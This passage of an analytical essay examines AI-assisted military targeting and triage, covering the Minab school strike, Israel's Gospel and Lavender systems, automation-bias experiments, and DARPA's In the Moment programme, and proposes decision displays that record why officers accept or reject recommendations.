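| Targets reviewed | 30 | 80 |
| Mistakes among them | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistakes caught | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Mistakes approved | 0.15 | 0.8 |

The faster officer catches nearly twice as many mistakes, but approves more than five times as many.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. A general may have had longer to consider each, because several people can approve targets and planners had chosen many of them before the war. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

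### Israel's targeting systems

In November 2023 the Israeli military wrote on its website that one of its systems, the Gospel, used AI to extract intelligence and recommend targets to an analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match would be a good sign if the analyst worked independently, but an analyst who accepted every recommendation would also produce one.

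There is much less agreement about a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was a man.

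The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

If the officers' figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people, and one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Calling Lavender a database would not change these figures. The two sides contradict each other on the main question, whether the analysts examined other evidence before accepting its output.

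### The school in Minab

As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Minab strike. Most public information about the cause comes from satellite images and unnamed officials.

The American target database still listed the school building as military. The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but the Iranians walled it off and gave it separate entrances between 2015 and 2016. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth.

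An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

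Repeated reviews are useful only if each one can find something that the others missed. If three reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a mistake, and they work from separate evidence, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. If all three rely on the same old photograph, they may all miss it. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had other evidence to check their scores against.

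Unnamed sources told CNN that senior officers had also bypassed more general alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, they did so for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets.

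The analyst's note identified the problem at this building but seems never to have reached the commanders. They did receive the alerts, which indicated only that the information was old. In a letter to the defence secretary, the American senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the department had ignored the analyst's concerns, and what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. The second question may be more useful if nobody with authority ever saw the note.

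A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound had caused the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding about the point of impact fits the other evidence, since forces working from an outdated entry would have aimed at the building itself.

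If CNN's sources are right, commanders did override a warning to check their information when they accepted the target at Minab. They would presumably have refused the target if they had known it was a school, so approving it was a commander's error. Skipping the check may instead have been a deliberate choice by an officer who knew that some old entries would be wrong but thought the time saved was worth the risk to civilian lives. Nothing public shows whether anyone weighed the decision that way.

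Planners seem to have had time for at least some checking. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Another half hour on each of 1,000 old targets would have taken 500 hours, or one day's work for about 63 analysts. But planners also added hundreds of targets in the final weeks, and the volume may have overwhelmed the staff. That could explain why nobody caught the mistake in February 2026, but not why nobody had corrected it since 2019.

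### Did AI cause the mistake?

Nobody has publicly shown that AI selected the school. Samaa TV's *US probe finds targeting mistake behind Iran school strike* reports that investigators considered the possibility early on, but officials thought human error was more likely than new technology. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for war with Iran for decades. O'Connor, summarising later press reports, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

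A slower staff using the same database would have started with the same false entry. They might have chosen fewer targets for the first day and left the school out, or had time to look at a newer image. Nobody can say how much difference the software made without knowing when the school entered the strike plan and how high Maven ranked it.

AI might also have prevented the strike by comparing old entries with recent images and flagging any supposed military building where a playground had since appeared. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those mistakes faster.

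Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody will check the results afterwards. The American military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen, it completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced this stage. The investigator submitted findings in April, but only a handful of officers could see them. Like the bail judges, officers who were still choosing targets had little chance to learn from the mistake.

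Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Too many recommendations to argue about

During the Second World War, a scientist usually made one recommendation at a time and explained it. Tizard had three weeks to check the figures in Cherwell's dehousing paper, and in 1944 ministers spent more than a month arguing over about 80 railway centres. American forces struck more than twelve times that many targets on the first day of strikes in Iran.

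A commander who receives a ranked list of 1,000 targets cannot give them all the same scrutiny. One entry may be wrong because it relies on an old photograph, and the list would not show the error. Commanders must also explain why they reject a target but may be able to accept one with a click. Approval without judgement is therefore probably a more common danger now than the stubborn refusals in wartime stories. This is an inference from how the systems work, since nobody has published figures that would confirm it.

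### Patriot crews and Stanislav Petrov

People acted on false alarms from military computers long before language models existed. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats instead of spotting false alarms. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

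The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting, but only nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, even a computer that misidentified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

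Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had reasoned this way twenty years earlier. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

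Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. The chance that an alarm was real would then be about

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) = 1 per cent.

Petrov had no such figures, and he later said he had been far from certain. He did not control any missiles, so his superiors might have waited even if he had reported the warning as genuine. But his decision was sound on the evidence he had, and would have been even if the attack had turned out to be real.

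Distrusting the machine is not always safer. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. Petrov also departed from what his instruments showed, but he had reasons that he could state and check against another sensor. The *Vincennes* crew misread their displays because they expected an attack.

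### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention and was usually right. When it did not flag an event, they missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without the computer missed only 3 per cent. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the other instruments showed the error.

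In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a security task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a great deal. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging when it is wrong.

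But these were members of the public answering a survey, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Officers have more training and much more reason to be careful, but they also face deadlines, orders and tiredness. The evidence about officers mostly concerns their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer who surveyed his colleagues at military colleges, reported in 2023 that they could support using an AI weapon without trusting it. Officers who say they distrust a system may therefore still approve its recommendations, and a survey cannot measure how often they would.

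A better test would insert known mistakes into realistic exercises and count how many the officers catch at different speeds. It would have to include mistakes like the one at Minab, where the machine and the officer's usual source of information give the same wrong answer.

### Machine-made plans against human ones

If machines made much better plans than people, it might be sensible to approve most of their plans quickly. The US Air Force compared the two in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, which gave software and human staff the same simulated problems. In one early comparison, people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in about ten seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, for example because it did not always choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

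Results improved quickly. In a later experiment, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes. This favours the software, because it seems to compare the best program with all the human teams. The difference is still large, and current models are considerably more capable than those of 2025.

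The percentages also exaggerate the practical advantage if a commander needs only one workable plan and can recognise it. If each human plan has an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of three is valid is

1 − 0.52³ = 0.86.

Ten plans from the best software would almost certainly include a valid one, so the comparison is between an 86 per cent chance of having at least one valid plan and a chance of nearly 100 per cent. The difference between 48 and 97 per cent matters much more if the commander cannot recognise a bad plan.

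The Air Force's measure also leaves out much of what earlier commanders argued about. A plan can be valid whether five people die or 20, and even if the strike shouldn't happen at all.

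## Designing decision support that shows why people disagree with it

When an officer rejects a machine's recommendation, the machine's designers need to know whether the officer disputed its facts or its priorities. They could try to avoid disputes about priorities by building the officer's priorities into the machine. In March 2022 DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme to find out whether people would trust such a machine to decide for them.

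The programme, In the Moment (ITM), began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Trusted medics disagree about the hardest of these decisions, so researchers have no agreed right answers to test an algorithm against. Instead, they test whether people would delegate these decisions to it.

### Copying a medic's priorities

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment*, excluded any system that would need a person to make the difficult decisions. In one of its examples, a field hospital's commander tunes the software before it is used, and it then decides according to the commander's priorities. DARPA contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose designers fix the priorities in advance. In war, a commander's priorities may change quickly.

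DARPA (2023) had CACI run the evaluation so that the organisations building the algorithms, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research, would not also evaluate them.

Researchers first measure a person's "attributes", the tendencies that affect difficult decisions. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes questions about an attribute called "volume of life". One question presents two casualties and five possible courses of action. Medics score high if they favour patients likely to survive and low if they favour the most critically injured.

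Cohn and colleagues turn a person's answers into a distribution, which shows both the usual tendency and how much the answers vary. They do the same for an algorithm and measure the distance between the two distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2.

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the distance ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose a medic favours the patients more likely to survive in 80 per cent of choices. An algorithm that does so in 70 per cent has a distribution 0.01 from the medic's, and one that does so in 20 per cent has a distribution 0.28 away.

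The medic and the algorithm can match perfectly on this measure and still disagree about individual patients. If each favours the more survivable patients in eight cases out of ten, the distance is zero. But if they have no exceptions in common, they disagree about four of the ten.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe how Kitware builds an algorithm with adjustable priorities. A language model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the user's target. With two attributes, the distance is

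√((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the option's scores and t₁ and t₂ are the targets. Changing the target does not change the scores, so a user can see which of the two caused a new recommendation. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an online forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage.

If the target for lives saved is 0.5, an option that scores 0.5 matches it better than an otherwise identical option that would save more people and scores 0.9. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible, but also cares about other things, needs to set weights instead of targets.

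*ALIGN* (2025) shows how much a target can matter. With a high target for "moral desert", the program prioritized treating someone who had tried to stop a thief over treating the thief. The scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) mostly test one such attribute at a time, but a real triage decision may involve several.

### Would medics delegate?

The programme's evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 military medical staff. They had recruited 75, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the army's 25th Infantry Division. They measured four attributes:

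- how much weight a medic gives to patients' moral responsibility for the situation
- how far the medic favours members of his or her own unit
- how far the medic puts his or her own safety first
- whether the medic would search for more casualties or stay with those already found

Participants then rated their trust in algorithms that matched their attributes closely, matched them poorly or ignored them. They tended to trust closer matches more, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between a matched algorithm and one that ignored their attributes, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

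Both results can be true, because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Participants who would have trusted neither algorithm with a patient still had to pick one. DARPA's preliminary targets for this phase were a preference of 85 per cent (80 per cent elsewhere in the same document) and a correlation of 0.5. The evaluators' results met the preference target but fell well short of the correlation target, although the evaluators did not calculate the correlation the way DARPA had specified.

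Earlier experiments had given less consistent results. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. In a later study they found a link for volume of life, but not for a second attribute, concern for patients' quality of life after treatment. They found a link for quality of life only when they rescored the answers by a new method. Since they developed that method after seeing the original results, it needs testing on new participants.

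The researchers also had few answers to judge anyone's priorities from. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they used about 12 for each attribute in the first trial and cut each scenario to six in the later study. With six questions, a medic who favours the more survivable patients 70 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of favouring them in three or fewer.

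In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choices as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 87 per cent greater. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so explaining its choices may increase trust without helping anyone notice a mistake.

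British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British government's defence laboratory (Dstl), describes the trials but gives no results. As in Cohn and colleagues' experiments, the participants did not know they were judging AI. This prevents their opinions of AI from affecting the results, but medics using such a system in war would know it was AI.

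### Trust is not correctness

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. This definition suits the purpose of the programme, which Turek ran, but a medic may be willing to delegate to an algorithm that makes bad decisions, particularly if the medic would have made the same ones.

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. Suppose treating one critically injured soldier would raise his chance of survival by 60 percentage points. In the same time, a medic could treat two other soldiers and raise each one's chance by 20 points. A medic who wants to save the most lives should treat the critical patient, because that saves 0.6 lives on average, compared with 0.4 for treating the other two. But a medic who wrongly thinks treatment would raise the critical patient's chance by only 30 points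 will choose the other two. A questionnaire would record this as a preference for patients with survivable injuries, and an algorithm that copied the choice would repeat the medic's error.

Cohn and colleagues may have reduced this problem in their later study by showing participants a standard estimate of how badly each casualty was hurt. When everyone has the same estimate, differences between their choices are more likely to reflect their values. Alignment first predicted trust in this study, but the researchers had also changed several other things.

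An algorithm should not copy some priorities, even if the questionnaire measures them perfectly. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who has to choose between two soldiers with equally serious injuries might treat a comrade first. An algorithm that applied the same preference to unequal injuries would violate the convention.

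Making people trust a system more is therefore a doubtful goal. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* lists higher trust ratings among the successes of ITM's first phase. But *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people often trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that a well-designed system may need to discourage this. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* also treats appropriate reliance as the aim. Researchers do not measure trust consistently either. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* describes methods ranging from questionnaires to eye tracking, and reports little convergence among them.

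### A display for one evacuation

A system could instead keep its own priorities and show users where theirs differ. Suppose eight wounded soldiers are waiting at a forward post, and five will die if nobody reaches them. A helicopter with a crew of four can fly there directly or by a longer, safer route, or an ambulance team of four can drive there after dark. If the enemy destroys either vehicle on the way, everyone on board dies and the wounded stay where they are.

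The display shows what would happen on average in 100 such missions:

| Option | Chance of losing the crew | Casualties who die | Crew who die | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 10% | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Longer flight | 2% | 206 | 8 | 214 |
| Ambulances after dark | 0.5% | 301 | 2 | 303 |

On the direct flight, one casualty dies if the helicopter gets through and five die if it does not. Over 100 flights, of which 90 get through, 90 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 140 casualties die. The software counts every death equally and recommends the direct flight.

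The forecasts appear separately from this choice of weights. In 1944 ministers debated both at once when deciding whether to bomb the French railways. The best evidence for separating the two comes from the child-protection trial in Colorado, where teams did better with software that forecast the risk and left the decision to them. But the trial did not compare this with software that recommended a decision.

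The display also shows how many more casualties one option saves than another for each additional crew member lost. The direct flight saves 66 more casualties than the longer one but loses 32 more crew members, a ratio of about two to one. Between the longer flight and the ambulances, the ratio is about 16 to one. A similar list in 1944 might have made ministers ask what they gained by bombing a city as far from the landing beaches as Marseille. McVay and colleagues leave helping decision-makers understand such tradeoffs to future research, so ITM has not yet shown that this approach works.

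Under the table, the display lists what the calculation leaves out, such as the later missions that a lost helicopter could have flown. A line like this in RAND's bombing study would have shown readers that the model gave no weight to aircrews' lives. Here, an officer could also use it to work out whether the omission matters. The direct flight saves 34 more lives in 100 missions but loses eight more helicopters. It is the worse choice if each lost helicopter would have saved more than about four lives (34 ÷ 8) on later missions.

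There is some evidence that knowing what a model ignores helps people use it. The Colorado teams seem to have concentrated on the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports that one patient said in an interview that knowing what information the algorithm considered would help build trust in a decision not to do another scan, although this comment is about trust rather than use.

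Users can also change a weight or a fact and see how the ranking changes. General Shoup needed something like this when he asked about leaving China out of the nuclear war plan, but the planners had no other version to show him. *ALIGN* shows that software can respond to such changes, but not that people make better decisions with it.

### Three officers reject the same recommendation

Suppose that Reed, Novak and Hale each face this decision on different days, and all choose the longer flight. A system that recorded only their choices would contain three identical overrides. This one asks what they would change and why:

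| Officer | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reed | Counts each crew death as 2.5 casualty deaths | Ordering healthy people into danger needs a stronger justification |
| Novak | Raises the risk on the direct route from 10% to 20% | A patrol has just seen an anti-aircraft gun there |
| Hale | Raises the risk on the direct route from 10% to 20% | The enemy shot down a helicopter there last week |

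Reed accepts every forecast. With her weight of 2.5, the direct flight scores 140 + 2.5 × 40 = 240 and the longer flight scores 206 + 2.5 × 8 = 226, so the longer flight is better because its score is lower. Her disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not remove it.

Novak knows about a gun that the forecasters don't. If the risk is 20 per cent, the direct flight causes 260 deaths in 100 missions, compared with 214 for the longer one. The forecasters would presumably make the same change if they knew, and they should pass the news to other crews.

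Hale has made a mistake, because the forecasters had already counted last week's loss in their 10 per cent risk estimate. If the display shows him the flights used in the estimate, he will probably withdraw his change and accept the direct flight. Hale and Novak entered the same number, so without their reasons nobody could tell Hale's mistake from Novak's useful warning.

Officers should give reasons for accepting recommendations too. If only overrides require an explanation, a tired officer has an incentive to accept, just as needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged Allegheny County staff from dropping cases. The most useful question to ask about an acceptance is what the officer checked besides the system's own data. At Minab, officers may have checked nothing else.

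### Checking the records against what happened

Reviewers should then compare both kinds of decision with their outcomes. For years, the Admiralty did not do this for its limit on convoy size. Reviews of AI can omit the same comparison if they assume that following the machine is a success. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counts lower override rates as a positive change in doctors' behaviour, but they are positive only if the rejected recommendations were usually right.

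Officers' reasons for disagreeing make an audit more informative. Reviewers can check whether Novak's gun was there and whether officers who cite patrol reports are usually right. They cannot use the number of deaths to judge Reed's weighting, because she chose to accept more deaths among the casualties to protect the crew. Her superiors can still decide whether she has the authority to make that choice.

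Reviewers would need a long time to learn much from outcomes alone. If the true risk is 20 per cent on one route and 10 per cent on another, 50 flights on each would produce about ten losses on the first and five on the second. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 3.5, so a gap of five would not be convincing evidence that the first route is more dangerous. Reviewers would learn more by also counting how often the enemy fired at the helicopters. As with the bail judges, nobody sees what would have happened on the flights that officers cancelled.

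The best reason to expect audits to help is the laboratory experiment in which people predicted reoffending fairly well when they got immediate feedback. An army could rarely give feedback that quickly, but it could do better than the American military did after the Minab strike.

### A way past the gatekeeper

None of this helps if the objection never reaches the person deciding. The proposal to remove bombers' gun turrets never reached Harris, and the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the target database. An analyst should be able to attach a signed objection to a recommendation, and the commander's display should show that objection. A copy should also go to someone outside the analyst's chain of command.

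The evidence for this is historical. The Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee put Harris, Slessor and the Admiralty in the same room, where no one could keep the others' case from Churchill. This is encouraging, but one committee is not enough to tell how often such an arrangement improves decisions.

If the system displayed too many objections, officers would soon learn to click past them. For example, if 300 of 1,000 targets carried a warning that the information was old, and 20 of those 300 were mistakes, only one warning in 15 would point to a real mistake. A note that a playground has appeared beside a supposed barracks is much harder to dismiss, so the system should display specific objections separately from automatic warnings.

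### When different priorities still help

Reed could benefit from the software even though she disagrees with its weights. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether to delegate should depend on how closely a system's values match the user's, how accurate it is and what it can do that the user cannot. Trusting a system with any problem that comes up requires an almost perfect match in values, but delegating one kind of problem can make sense even if the match is poor.

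If Reed followed the software's recommendation when the risk was 10 per cent, she would lose 14 points per 100 missions by her own scoring (240 − 226). Suppose that on some days the risk is 20 per cent, but without the software she would believe it was only 5. She would then choose the direct flight and lose 154 points, because it scores 180 + 2.5 × 80 = 380. The software would have recommended the longer flight. If the risk is 10 per cent on all the other days, she would do better to follow the software every time, provided that she would otherwise make this mistake on more than about one mission in 12.

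She would do even better by using the software's forecasts with her own weights, as the display allows. Delegating completely is attractive mainly when she has no time to do this.

An assistant that shares a user's preferences can be less useful than one that does not. In Song and colleagues' map program example, Alice benefits because the program leaves out the route she tends to confuse with the best one. A program with exactly her preferences would shortlist both routes, so she would choose no better than she would alone. Similarly, an algorithm that copied a medic perfectly might offer little help with the choices the medic finds hardest.

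This result is also an argument against showing users every option, but a short list can leave out the option someone would prefer. An officer who gave the crew's lives more than about 16 times the weight would prefer the ambulances, but wouldn't see them if the evacuation display showed only the two options with the fewest total deaths. A display could show two or three options at first and let the user open the rest.

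Song and colleagues also consider a single assistant that serves many people with different preferences. The assistant that maximizes total benefit never randomizes its ranking, but in some cases only a randomized ranking can make every user better off. ITM would avoid this problem by giving each commander a personal algorithm. A wounded soldier's treatment would then depend on whose priorities the software had copied, although it already depends on which medic is on duty.

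### Objections

Lack of time is a serious problem for any system that asks people to explain themselves. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, too quickly to wait for a person. In those cases officers would have to settle the weights beforehand, as DARPA suggested for its hospital commander, and explain their choices at that time.

When officers have hours to review recommendations but too many to examine each one closely, they could examine a sample. Spending 30 seconds on a reason for each of 1,000 targets would take more than eight hours, and many of the reasons would be worthless. In the same time, they could spend ten minutes on each of 50 targets chosen at random. If 2 per cent of the targets were mistakes, the sample would include at least one about 64 per cent of the time. Finding one would be a good reason to stop and check the other targets.

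A table of expected deaths can also make guesses look like measurements. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) proposes that software report its uncertainty in a form that suits the decision, and works through an imaginary disaster in which a person makes the final triage decisions. The most useful figure on the evacuation display might be the risk at which the recommendation changes. The direct flight causes fewer deaths if the chance of losing the helicopter is below about 14 per cent, so an officer who thinks the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent does not need a more exact estimate. But showing this threshold would not reveal a mistake that nobody had thought of, such as listing a school as a military building.

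Many people find it repugnant to put an exchange rate on lives, but they can choose an option without entering one. If an officer with these forecasts is weighing lives at all, choosing the longer flight shows that the officer gives a crew member's life between about two and 16 times the weight of a casualty's. Some objections, like Shoup's, are not about weights, so the display should let users rule out an option completely and record why, without expressing the objection as a very large weight.

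Officers may invent their reasons after they decide. Recording the reason before the outcome is known prevents them from changing it to fit the outcome, but they can still decide by instinct and then pick a respectable explanation from a menu. Reasons that include a checkable fact, like Novak's, are harder to fake. Reviewers can also compare officers' stated reasons with their actions over many decisions.

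Finally, users may adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted. If Hale already preferred the longer flight, he could raise the weight on the crew's lives to 2.1, just past the point where the ranking changes. The system could have him enter his weights before it showed him the ranking, and record every later change. It should still allow changes, because people sometimes discover what they value only when they see the consequences of their first answer. But if Hale used 2.1 for his own unit's crew in the morning and 1 for an allied crew in the afternoon, a reviewer would have good reason to ask him why.
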